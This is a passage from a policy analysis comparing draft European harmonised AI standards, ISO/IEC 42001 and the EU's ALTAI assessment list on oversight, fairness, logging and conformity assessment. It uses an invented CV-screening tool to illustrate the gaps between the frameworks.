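An auditor can follow this trail from the law to the test record. Step 4 is the weak point because the supplier sets the limits. The invented test shows that the reversal function works, but a recruiter who never looks at the rejections will never use it. The draft partly addresses this by requiring validation, which it defines as confirming that the specified requirements are adequate for the system's purpose. An auditor could argue that a working reversal function is not adequate oversight, but would need an outside definition of adequate oversight, which the standard on human oversight is supposed to supply.

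EN 18286 alone cannot give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act's requirements on logging, transparency, human oversight and robustness, which are in Articles 12 to 15. An annex to the draft lists the legal provisions for which the standard gives that presumption: most of Article 17 on quality management, Article 72 on monitoring after sale, and one sentence of Article 11 on technical documentation. Articles 12 to 15 are not on the list. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* likewise presents the published standard as a route to conformity with Article 17 in particular.

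The European consumer body ANEC, which helped draft EN 18286, expects more from the standard and, in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), welcomes stronger safeguards against "unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". Such safeguards are plausible once the other standards exist. Until then, a supplier that advertises conformity with EN 18286 has shown that it runs an orderly process for meeting the law, but its customers still have to ask what that process produced.

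### Fundamental rights in the quality standard

The draft gives more weight to fundamental rights than ISO/IEC 42001 does. The introduction explains them with reference to the EU Charter, and under the first requirement the provider must run its quality management system "in order to protect health, safety and fundamental rights". Top management must make someone responsible for ensuring that risk management covers them. These requirements bind the provider, and an auditor can ask for names and records.

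Consultation with the people whose rights are at stake is only a recommendation. The draft twice states that the provider "should consider" it, once when settling the system's purpose and once during validation, and refers to an informative annex for the method. The annex recommends these steps:

- plan the staff and money for the consultation;
- identify who could suffer, with a focus on disadvantaged groups;
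- set objectives, such as deciding which risks are acceptable;
- choose a method, and give people enough information about the system to respond to it;
- record the findings and tell the participants what came of them.

The annex advises the provider to start before design begins and to speak to affected people directly. If direct contact is impossible, the provider should consider alternatives such as independent experts and human rights organisations.

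In one example, about systems that recruit or manage workers, the draft calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives on which impacts to investigate. But examples do not add requirements, and this one illustrates a recommendation (a "should"), so a provider that never spoke to a job applicant could still conform. Another clause gives an auditor slightly more to check, because it requires the provider to consider the need to involve affected persons, where applicable. The provider would have to show that it had considered this, but it could have decided not to involve them.

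The provisions for employees who notice a problem are similarly weak. The provider "can" set up a channel for reporting concerns, but in standards "can" expresses only a possibility, which is weaker than advice. If the provider does set up a channel, it should protect people from reprisals.

### The gap between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act

CEN and CENELEC put the existing standard ISO/IEC 42001 to an enquiry, open until 12 February 2026, with a view to adopting it as a European standard. But ETUC reports that they never intended to harmonise it under the Act. EN 18286 was the candidate for covering the Act's requirements, especially on health, safety and fundamental rights.

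The draft of EN 18286 shows why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act. The draft borrows clauses on policy, management and objectives from ISO/IEC 42001, but states that its objectives rest on different criteria "as a result of the regulatory purpose". Under ISO/IEC 42001, organisations can choose which values to adopt as objectives, whereas legal duties apply regardless of what an organisation chooses. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 also covers an organisation's management, but the Act applies to each high-risk system, so the European draft calls for requirements, tests, technical documentation and instructions for every system.

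An annex compares the two standards clause by clause. It lists no equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001 for the strategy for regulatory compliance or for the chapter on operation and control, which includes monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. This somewhat overstates the gap, because the annex covers only the main clauses and omits the optional controls, some of which concern monitoring and suppliers.

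A supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse much of its work on leadership, competence and documents. ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter than the European draft on internal audits. It requires them, whereas the draft's chapter on performance evaluation mentions audits only as information that a management review "should" include.

### Harm and acceptable risk

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, defines harm for the other standards. The logging draft reproduces its definition, which covers damage to people's health and "interference with fundamental rights". According to a note, the interference can be psychological, societal or economic, and it counts even if the person is unaware of it. If a CV tool unlawfully rejects an older applicant because of her age, she has therefore suffered harm, even if she believes that a recruiter read her application.

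The definition of harm narrowed during drafting. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which cites prEN 18228 as its source, also counts damage to property or the environment as harm. In the May 2026 version, such damage counts only if it can injure people's health or interfere with their rights. A model's electricity use therefore falls outside the risk process unless someone can link it to an injury or a rights infringement.

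CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the free preview of the draft, defines risk by the probability of harm and its severity. Severity does not have to be expressed as a number when the harm is to fundamental rights. The October draft of EN 18286 lists what to consider, including how many people's rights are at risk, whether anyone can remedy the harm, and whether those affected include children or other especially exposed groups. A CV-screening tool would raise concern about the number of people affected, because one supplier's product can screen applicants for hundreds of employers.

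The provider then has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The preview states that the standard requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves the criteria to the organisation, but the European draft limits the choice in three ways:

- It concerns risks to people and explicitly not "risk faced by organizations", so a supplier cannot offset discrimination against its own commercial exposure.
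- The criteria have to be objective, and an annex discusses the evidence for them.
- The provider has to take the state of the art into account, meaning what is generally accepted as good practice and not the latest research.

The reference to the state of the art could work against applicants. If most CV tools on the market disadvantage older people to some degree, a supplier may argue that a similar result is good practice. The guidance on setting criteria for interference with rights is in Annex C, which is informative and so sets no requirements.

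The drafts also differ on how to verify that measures against such risks work. The October draft of EN 18286 takes its definition of verification from prEN 18228, with a note that for fundamental rights verification can include consulting affected people, testing under real conditions and review by independent experts. The definition in the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228 no longer has the note. The drafters may have moved its content elsewhere, since that draft has a clause on testing in real-world conditions.

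### Logging and the kind of harm

The logging draft, prEN 18229-1, requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. The logs must help people spot dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and follow its daily operation. The draft defines traceability as the ability of a provider or authority to reconstruct from the logs whether the system ran as the version on the market and within its intended purpose. The definition does not mention the people the system affects.

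How much a provider must record depends on the possible harm. The provider checks the hazardous situations from its risk analysis against a table of questions, each of which can add requirements. The first question, which is included in the free preview, is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace it to its cause.

Whether the harm from a CV tool is reversible is debatable. An employer can reconsider a wrongly rejected applicant the following week, but once someone else has the job, the loss is hard to undo. If the supplier treats the harm as irreversible, the retention period is hard to set, because discrimination may surface only years later, when a researcher or a court compares thousands of decisions. A supplier that classes the harm as reversible avoids this problem, so an auditor should look closely at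 that classification.

The draft's contents list has a clause on the people involved in a review, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. For other systems, human overrides, such as a recruiter's, might be recorded among the events that help a deployer monitor operation. An employer that wants proof of human review would be wise to ask for override records in its contract.

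### Human oversight as a set of functions

The contents list of prEN 18229-3, which DIN publishes, has 35 headings on oversight alone. The headings show how the drafters divided the subject, but not how strict the clauses are.

The draft has three categories of oversight measure. In a retrospective review, a recruiter using a CV-screening tool could check last week's rejections. In an alert-triggered intervention, the tool might stop at a badly scanned CV and alert a person. Continuous monitoring means watching the system while it runs, which suits a factory machine better than a recruitment tool.

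Choosing between them is part of risk management, and one heading concerns the reaction timeframe. If a CV tool sends rejections at midnight, a reviewer at nine the next morning can correct a decision, but only after the rejection has gone out. An automated system that can cause injury within a second leaves no time for a person to react, and the draft has a separate clause for cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Another heading, "Overload and conflict", seems to cover a recruiter who clicks through three hundred rejections in a morning.

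VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, summarises what Article 14 of the Act requires for human oversight. Most of VDE's points have a counterpart in the draft. The last column of the table illustrates the points for a CV tool.

| Article 14, as VDE summarises it | Headings in prEN 18229-3 | Possible measure in a CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do | Training material | A warning that scores are unreliable for people who change careers |
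| Prevent automation bias | Awareness of it; testing for it | Trial batches that contain deliberately wrong scores |
| Interpret the output correctly | Interpretation support | The main reasons shown beside each score |
| Disregard the output | Disregard | The recruiter decides without the score |
| Override it | Override | The recruiter moves a rejected applicant to the shortlist |
| Reverse it | Reverse | The recruiter withdraws a rejection already issued |
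| Intervene or stop the system | Safe state transition | The tool stops and keeps all pending rejections unsent |

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The clause on testing for it could matter more than any of the controls, since people who oversee AI systems often miss the systems' mistakes. A supplier can prove that an override function exists by using it once, but testing for automation bias requires having people use the tool and counting how often they accept a wrong score. Such a test would come close to a performance requirement for oversight. Its value depends largely on whether the clause sets a pass mark or leaves this to the supplier, and on whether the people tested resemble recruiters with a real workload.

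The Act allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system or to specify measures for the deployer. A provider might save money by writing "a recruiter must check every result" in the manual and leaving the rest of the oversight to deployers. The draft includes clauses on the conditions for such measures and on limits to residual risk, which suggests that the drafters anticipated this problem.

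### Bias: a metric, a tolerance and a profile

The draft on bias, prEN 18283, covers both the data and the design of the algorithm. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes in its scope any bias that the provider and the deployer do not want, judged by their own specification of the system. This suits engineers, who need a specification to test against, but a supplier could specify that its tool should prefer recent graduates, and the resulting disadvantage for older applicants would then be part of the design. Discrimination law would still apply, but an auditor who checks only against this standard might have less reason to object.

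According to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026), the draft requires the provider to start from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter and identify the groups at risk. For each risk, the provider must choose a metric and justify the choice, because the common fairness metrics cannot all be optimised at once. It must also set its tolerances before testing. The groups, metrics and tolerances go into a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

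Fixing the tolerance in advance prevents suppliers from choosing one to fit their test results. Otherwise, a supplier that found a gap of seven percentage points between younger and older applicants could declare ten points acceptable. If the bias profile is dated, an auditor can check that the supplier set the tolerance before it had the result.

The supplier also has to show that the system is acceptable. Suppose a supplier sets a tolerance of 5 percentage points and tests its CV tool on 200 younger and 200 older applicants with comparable qualifications. The tool selects 30% of the younger applicants and 27% of the older ones. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +12 points. The difference is not statistically significant, so the supplier might present this as a pass. But if the supplier has to show that the difference is within the tolerance,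 the same result is a failure, because a gap of up to 12 points remains possible.

With 5,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to between 1.2 and 4.8 points. The tool now passes under the supplier's tolerance, although the test also shows that it selects fewer older applicants. An auditor can check the calculation and the date, but under the draft as Napolitano describes it, the provider chooses the tolerance.

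Another limit Napolitano reports is that testing is mandatory for the data and the system's output, but only recommended for outcomes in the real world. The supplier of a hiring tool, for example, would have to examine the scores the tool gives older applicants, but not whether recruiters then invite fewer of them to interview, perhaps because they trust low scores more when the applicant is older.

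The bias standard also has a weaker legal position than its subject suggests. In October 2025 the drafters treated it as a supporting standard, which the dataset standard, prEN 18284, would refer to in order to meet the Act's provisions on bias in data. They expected the dataset standard to carry the link to Article 10. The bias standard is still an advance on earlier work. *Standardised bias?* notes that two earlier European documents on data and bias were only technical recommendations or specifications, not standards.

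### The expert group's seven requirements in the European standards

Most of the expert group's requirements have some counterpart among the European standards, but often for only part of their content.

| Requirement | Standard of its own | Clause or recommendation only | No evident counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | | Human agency in a wider sense |
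| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy and robustness; cybersecurity; risk management | | |
| Privacy and data governance | Dataset quality | Privacy, in the clauses on logs | |
| Transparency | Transparency; logging | | |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Bias | Accessibility; consultation with affected people | |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Evaluation of environmental impact | Environment, as a "should" in the draft of EN 18286 | Effects on society as a whole |
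| Accountability | | Roles, records and incident reports, in the draft of EN 18286 | Redress for affected people |

A standard covers transparency, but the legal requirement behind it concerns information for deployers, which in recruitment means employers. The standards reduce fairness to managing bias, which an auditor can measure, and omit the broader idea of treating applicants decently.

The draft of EN 18286 only recommends that providers identify and reduce environmental impacts. A separate standard on evaluating these impacts, prEN 18287, is in development, but the draft of EN 18286 does not list it among the standards that support the Act, so it may remain purely voluntary. The European drafts protect society as a whole less than ISO/IEC 42001, which at least offers a control on assessing societal effects. The drafts count a societal effect as harm only if it damages someone's health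 or interferes with fundamental rights.

EN 18286 addresses accountability throughout, although the topic has no standard of its own. The draft obliges the provider to name responsible people, correct nonconformities and inform the authorities if a system presents a risk. Serious incidents include breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory CV tool could trigger a report even if nobody was physically hurt. These duties make the provider answerable to authorities and customers, but the draft says only that a management review "should" take an applicant's complaint into account.

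### Who checks conformity

The draft of EN 18286 instructs providers to write their documentation "for an audience of auditors" and to keep it available to notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess products under EU law. But Napolitano points out that most high-risk systems in employment, credit, education and welfare need no external audit before use, and that the developer itself assesses whether they meet the requirements. A provider can also declare that its system is not high-risk.

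A supplier of a CV tool may therefore choose the fairness metric, set the tolerance, run the test and approve the result. Harmonised standards make this process more disciplined by requiring the supplier to keep a record that someone else could check later. CEN and CENELEC are also developing a framework for conformity assessment, prEN 18285. But the presumption of conformity applies equally to suppliers that assess themselves and those that pay for an independent audit.

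After a system is sold, the draft of EN 18286 requires its provider to hand over documentation, including any logs under the provider's control, when a competent authority makes a reasoned request. But the authority needs a reason to ask, and applicants will struggle to give it one because only the provider and the authorities have access to the bias profile. Napolitano cites the case of Facebook's job advertisements, which came to light only because an outside organisation, Global Witness, investigated. In France, it found that the platform showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics to women 6% of the time. The French equalities regulator and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights both found the system discriminatory, and Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French decision.

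## The EU assessment list set against the standards

Most suppliers of high-risk AI systems will assess themselves under the AI Act. The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is also a self-assessment, but it contains questions rather than requirements. Some of the questions cover addiction and manipulation, which the European standards do not appear to address. A company can answer every ALTAI question without measuring how its system treats people. Several research teams have compared ALTAI or the AI Act with the standards, and their results depend heavily on what they counted as a match.

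### From the guidelines to the list

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 included a first assessment list, which more than 350 stakeholders piloted between June and December 2019. The group's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, published in July 2020, lists three sources of the pilot feedback: fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies, two public questionnaires for technical and non-technical respondents, and suggestions through the AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum.

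*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the website version from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, lists the changes that followed. The group shortened the list, removed overlapping questions, separated legal obligations from recommendations and cut back on adjectives that are open to interpretation. ISO/IEC bans phrases such as "sufficiently strong" for a similar reason, but the group was less strict. The final list still has questions about "adequate" logging and "appropriate" training material.

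ALTAI is voluntary. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that the AI Act refers to the underlying guidelines in its recitals, the explanatory preamble to the law. According to Recital 7, the Act should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27 discusses the seven requirements, and Recital 165 encourages providers to adopt further requirements of this kind voluntarily. Recitals help to interpret a law but place no duties on a supplier, so an authority could not penalise the supplier of a CV tool just for ignoring ALTAI.

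### How the questions work

Before starting the list, an organisation should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The expert group suggests questions for it on discrimination, children's rights, data protection and freedom of expression. The list divides the seven requirements into 19 subsections, and a glossary defines the main terms.

Some questions concern a risk, such as whether end-users could come to rely on the system too much. Others concern a measure, such as whether the organisation has procedures against over-reliance. The question about the measure often follows the one about the risk, so an employer convinced that its recruiters are too experienced to trust a score blindly has little reason to read on. Counting the "yes" answers would also be a mistake, because a "yes" about a risk is a warning while a "yes" about a measure is reassuring.

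One question is whether the people who oversee the system have had specific training. A thorough employer might answer that all six of its recruiters took a half-day course in March, that the course included twenty wrongly scored CVs, and that the two recruiters who missed most of them took it again. Another employer might just write "yes", which also answers the question. A few questions need more than a yes or no, such as how exposed the system is to cyberattacks and how long the organisation will provide security updates.

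The group recommends that a multidisciplinary team complete the list, and gives as examples of members designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-end staff, compliance officers and managers. These examples do not include the people a system affects, although the list later covers whether the organisation consulted them. Organisations may add or drop questions to suit their sector and system. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation that drops a control has to justify this in its statement of applicability, but ALTAI does not require organisations to justify dropping a question.

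### Oversight, transparency and robustness

The subsection on human oversight has five questions. For the first, the organisation chooses from a list of descriptions, three of which are forms of oversight:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision, as when a recruiter confirms each rejection.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** people can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation, as when a manager checks the weekly rejection figures.
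- **Human-in-command:** people oversee the system's overall activity, including its social effects, and decide when to use it, as when an employer decides not to use the tool for senior posts.

The remaining questions cover training for overseers, ways to detect and respond to adverse effects, a stop button or procedure for safely aborting an operation, and special measures for self-learning or autonomous systems. The expert group says in the glossary that human-in-the-loop oversight is often neither possible nor desirable. It adds that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

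None of these questions covers whether the overseers notice mistakes. The subsection on human agency addresses over-reliance, but only through questions about the risk and about procedures against it. The European draft on human oversight, by contrast, has a clause on testing for automation bias.

ALTAI divides transparency into traceability, communication and explainability. Under traceability, the organisation considers whether it can trace which data and which model or rules led to a decision, and whether it keeps adequate logs. Under communication, it considers whether users know the system's purpose, limits and error rates. Under explainability, it considers only two questions, whether it explained the decisions to users and whether it continuously surveys them on whether they understand. The survey question is unusual in ALTAI because it concerns the effect of a measure and not just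 its existence.

The group writes in its introduction to explainability that the people affected by a decision should be able to understand it, as far as possible, so that they can contest it. But the two questions mention only users, which in recruitment most naturally means the recruiters. Applicants are covered under human agency, in a question about whether end-users and "subjects" (the people a system affects) are aware that a decision comes from an algorithm. Anyone who compared only ALTAI's transparency chapter with a standard's would wrongly conclude that ALTAI ignores applicants on this point.

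The questions on technical robustness and safety cover attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data, and whether the organisation has tried to break into its own system. They also cover risk metrics, backup systems, tested fallback plans, and what happens when the system produces a low-confidence result. One question is whether the organisation has a way to tell when the system has changed enough to need a new review, which matters for tools that suppliers retrain after release.

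In a footnote, the group warns that accuracy may be the wrong measure. If 95% of applicants are unsuitable for a post, a CV tool that rejects everyone is 95% accurate. The group therefore suggests monitoring false positives and false negatives too, but lets the organisation decide how many of each are acceptable.

### Thresholds, evidence and the assessor

ALTAI sets no thresholds for any of the seven requirements. It also has no rules of evidence, such as how many decisions to sample or which records should support an answer. The organisation's own team can do the assessment without an independent assessor. Two questions under accountability ask whether independent third parties can audit the system and whether the organisation has planned for outside review, but an organisation can answer "no" to both and still complete the list. The expert group therefore does not guarantee that a system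 assessed with ALTAI complies with the seven requirements.

These omissions are partly deliberate. The group wanted to encourage reflection and build a culture of trustworthy AI within organisations, and open questions could prompt more discussion than numerical limits. This flexibility also lets organisations use the same list for a chatbot and a medical device, but it leaves outsiders with little to check.

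A list of questions can also call for evidence. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Assessors work through a detailed questionnaire on fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The evidence then supports an argument that the system satisfies the requirements. This argument gives an auditor more to dispute than a bare "yes" would. The auditor could object, for instance, that the test data contained too few older applicants.

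Even a well-documented catalogue does not replace the legal procedure. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), a study of job-matching software, notes that such catalogues do not lead to an EU declaration of conformity, in which a provider states that its product meets the law. The catalogues generally predate the harmonised standards or were written outside the standards bodies. The supplier of a CV tool can reuse its catalogue answers and test records, but must still show that the tool meets each legal requirement.

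### Matching by activity and by keyword

*Comparison and analysis of 3 Key AI documents* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2022) presents an initial comparison of ALTAI with the proposed AI Act and the then-draft ISO/IEC 42001. It focuses on the activities in each document and uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. The paper produces a graph in RDF, a machine-readable format, which other researchers can extend as the texts change.

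Matching by activity works better for some provisions than for others. Training the people who oversee a system is an activity, so an ALTAI question about it can be linked to a duty in a management standard. The question of whether a system could make people emotionally dependent on it is about an effect, which is harder to place on a map of activities. Such a map is therefore likely to represent ISO/IEC 42001, which consists mostly of activities, more fully than ALTAI.

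The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has compared standards with the AI Act since the Commission proposed it. In *AI Standardisation Landscape*, Nativi and De Nigris (2021) examined 22 documents from ISO/IEC and ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. They divided the proposal into eight requirements with sub-requirements, drew up keywords for each, and used supervised text mining to find the relevant paragraphs. They then scored each document from 0 to 1 on how far it would help put each requirement into practice.

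The draft of ISO/IEC 42001 had the highest overall score, 0.79. Its scores for the individual requirements were:

| Requirement in the proposed Act | Draft ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | 1 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 1 |
| Quality management | 1 |
| Risk management | 0.83 |
| Transparency and information to users | 0.75 |
| Data and data governance | 0.5 |
| Technical documentation | 0.5 |
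| Record-keeping | 0 |

The overall score excludes any requirement on which a standard scores zero. Nativi and De Nigris chose this method to avoid penalising standards that concentrate on a few requirements, but it makes standards with gaps look better than they are. If the average included all eight requirements, ISO/IEC 42001 would score 0.70, and ISO/IEC 38507, on the governance of AI in organisations, would fall from 0.76 to 0.48.

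The full mark for human oversight seems odd because the published ISO/IEC 42001 mentions oversight only in its guidance. All the oversight scores in the study are 0, 0.33 or 1, which suggests that they reflect how many of the three sub-requirements a text touches on. Such a score is weak evidence of whether the text binds anyone. Nativi and De Nigris described the oversight guidance in the best-scoring standards as mostly broad, and thought that developers might need more specific standards for particular sectors. The zero for record-keeping is either out of date or a mistake, because the published standard has a control on event logs.

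Later work at the Joint Research Centre relied more on expert judgement. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that the international standards under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements, and that the European bodies already planned to fill many of the remaining gaps. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues separately analysed IEEE specifications and found that some specifications covered important gaps identified in the earlier studies.

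The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* then noted that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. Two documents can therefore both require a risk assessment but mean different things by it, which a keyword search would miss. For an employer, the risk of a biased CV tool is a lawsuit or a bad hire, but for an applicant it is not getting the job. The Centre also points out that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. By that test, the oversight guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 does little to show conformity, despite the full mark in 2021.

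### Comparing topics and security weaknesses

For the Delft master's thesis *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, Sewandono (2023) searched the literature and found fourteen frameworks for AI audits, including ALTAI. Sewandono coded their contents and compared them with four common frameworks and standards for IT audits. The AI frameworks had to cover a broader range of topics because AI systems affect more people in more ways. Sewandono also found that software dashboards could handle technical parts of an audit but fell short on matters that depend on context, such as human oversight and societal well-being.

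The thesis also suggests why auditors might want a list like ALTAI even though it lacks audit criteria. AI auditors at a Dutch accountancy firm told Sewandono that they were assembling questions from several frameworks and had trouble combining them and deciding which were relevant. The seven headings of the general framework he built for them are almost identical to ALTAI's. The interviews covered only one firm, so other auditors may work differently.

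*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports a narrower comparison of ALTAI, the NIST framework and the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator. Five researchers read each document line by line and recorded any recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written. They rated each concern by multiplying its probability (1 to 5) by its severity (1 to 4). Four industry experts then reviewed a selection of the concerns, and a concern was kept if at least three experts agreed with it.

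The team counted 136 concerns, 30 of them about the British toolkit. One table in the paper assigns 78 to ALTAI and 28 to the NIST framework, but the rest of the text reverses these two numbers. The breakdown by cause supports 28 for ALTAI, with 19 under-defined processes, 5 ambiguous specifications and 4 data vulnerabilities.

The paper's main result for ALTAI is that it is the most exposed to attack, with an index of 0.51 compared with 0.29 for the NIST framework and 0.30 for the toolkit. The index multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk, then adds the products. The two shares are usually similar, so the index is close to the sum of the squared shares, which for ALTAI is (19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)², or 0.51. The index therefore mainly measures how concentrated the concerns are in a single cause, and a document with hundreds of weaknesses spread evenly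 across the causes would score lower than ALTAI.

A second index, the average "root cause" score, has a similar flaw. Each document's scores are shares that add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of causes. ALTAI averages 0.33 because it has three causes, and the other two documents average 0.25 because they have four. The researchers interpret ALTAI's higher average as a greater concentration of weaknesses.

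In the line-by-line reading of ALTAI, the researchers agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). Of the 28 concerns they identified, 19 were about processes that ALTAI does not define in enough detail, which fits its lack of thresholds and rules of evidence. The researchers acknowledge that the expert group did not write ALTAI as a security guide, although some organisations use it as one.

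### What the wording cannot show

Several publications from 2026 examine the limits of such mappings. Dhiman argues that the usual "crosswalks", tables that match clauses in one document to articles in another, hide differences in whether a document is binding, whether it governs a system or an organisation, and how it defines risk. The proposed alternative keeps these differences visible in five layers, from purpose to evidence, and groups the work into eight governance areas. A company could then keep a single library of controls without assuming that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 satisfies the Act. Dhiman has not yet tested the scheme in long-term field studies.

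*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) uses desk research to rate governance instruments on seven dimensions. Both the NIST framework and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are rated "strong" on three of them. This equal count doesn't reflect the difference in legal force between the NIST framework, which is voluntary advice, and the AI Act's rules, which are law.

Sorting measures by type before comparing them can also help. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework based on ALTAI's requirements, classifies measures as technical, organisational or both. A stop button for a CV tool is technical, for example, and a course for recruiters is organisational. An auditor of a management system can find the course in the staff records, but someone has to test the stop button to confirm that it works.

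Even a careful comparison covers only the wording of the texts. If two texts both require training, comparing them cannot show whether anyone attended or whether the training helped. The 2025 security study assumed flawless implementation, which no employer achieves. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) measures how many of the Act's provisions compliance checkers cover, but does not establish whether their results are legally correct. Comparisons also become outdated quickly. Those from 2021 and 2022 used the proposed Act and a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, both of which later changed.

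### A CV-screening tool under three documents

Suppose an employer buys a tool that scores CVs and proposes to reject applicants below a certain score. The following facts are invented:

- In one morning, a recruiter confirmed 300 proposed rejections but opened only 12 of the CVs.
- The employer did not tell applicants that software would score them.
- In the supplier's test with 5,000 younger and 5,000 older applicants of comparable ability, the tool selected 30% of the younger group and 24% of the older group.

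The table paraphrases the closest provisions. The European standards in the last column are drafts.

| Value | ALTAI question | ISO/IEC 42001 control | European clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Have the overseers had training, and are there procedures against over-reliance? | Use the system in line with its documentation | Override function; testing for automation bias (prEN 18229-3) |
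| Transparency | Do end-users and subjects know that the decision comes from an algorithm? | Determine and document duties to report information to interested parties | Information for deployers (prEN 18229-2) |
| Fairness | Did you consult affected communities on the definition of fairness, and measure the result? | Assess and document effects on individuals and groups | Choose a metric and a tolerance before testing (prEN 18283) |

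**Human oversight.** The employer can truthfully answer "yes" to both ALTAI questions if the recruiter took a course and was given written instructions to read every CV. The questions might prompt a team to think about over-reliance for the first time, but answering them would not reveal the 288 unopened CVs. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could find them if the employer adopted the control, the manual requires a review of each rejection, and the software records which files a recruiter opened.

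The European clause applies earlier, when the supplier designs and tests the tool. A good test for automation bias could show that recruiters tend to accept wrong scores, and the supplier could then change the screen or limit how many rejections a person can confirm at once. But the draft is mainly for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service, according to StandICT.eu. An auditor who checks the supplier will not see what a customer's recruiter did with the tool. Logs could help to connect the supplier's audit with the recruiter's actions, and the Joint Research Centre suggests that standards should list users' actions and decisions among the basic items to record.

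**Transparency.** ALTAI deals with the applicants most directly, since an employer answering its question truthfully must say "no", but that answer has no consequence unless the employer chooses to act on it. An employer that has never looked into its duties to inform applicants would fail the ISO/IEC 42001 control, but one that looked and found none would not. A manual that leaves out the tool's error rates for older applicants should fail the European transparency standard, but that standard does not cover the employer's failure to inform the applicants.

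**Fairness.** The supplier measured the result, so it can answer "yes" to that part of the ALTAI question however large the gap is. The part about consultation is more demanding than the draft European quality standard, which only recommends that providers consult affected people. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation must document the six-point gap, but its management may still accept the risk if the law allows it.

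Only the European draft has a pass-or-fail rule for the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4.3 to 7.7 points. A supplier therefore passes if it set a tolerance of 10 points before the test, but if it chose 5 points, it cannot show that its tool is within the limit.

The three documents also address different people. The "you" in ALTAI can be a developer, a buyer or a user of the system, so the supplier and the employer could each assume that the other will answer the question about applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to whichever organisation adopts it, and the European standards apply mainly to the supplier. An employer can partly make up for this by turning its ALTAI answers into its own rules. For example, if it responds to the "no" on transparency by promising in its AI policy to notify every applicant, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can check whether the employer sent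 the notices.

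## Whether standards should name values or turn them into checks

An auditor cannot test the requirement "AI systems shall be fair". An auditor can test "selection rates shall not differ by more than five percentage points", but that wording commits the standard to one definition of fairness. Researchers disagree about which kind of requirement does more harm. Those who favour checks argue that a principle alone gives no guidance. Those who want standards to keep naming values reply that a check can miss the value it stands for, and that nobody will notice if the text no longer names that value. Researchers also disagree about who should decide, because turning a value into a check involves choices, and in Europe private committees make many of them.

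### Principles that nobody can fail

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that most of these principles are too vague to guide action. Fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts": reasonable people with different political views interpret them differently and would ask different things of the same system. One supplier of CV-screening tools may think fairness means picking the best candidates, while another thinks it means inviting equal shares of each group. Both can sign the same declaration, and perhaps improve their reputation, without changing their tools.

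Mittelstadt compares AI with medicine, where broad principles have had real influence. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and can lose their licence for negligence. Ethics committees and professional boards have spent decades turning the principles into rules for particular cases. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient whose interests come first, mostly work for companies with duties to shareholders, and need no licence. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis finding that the mere existence of a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and built them into their culture.

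*From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) describes the same gap from the developer's side. It refers to more than 70 documents that recommended principles within three years, and cites a survey in which 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources for ethical questions. Vague principles also allow "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever principles justify what it already does. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves some room for this, since an employer could buy a CV tool and then choose the optional objectives it already meets.

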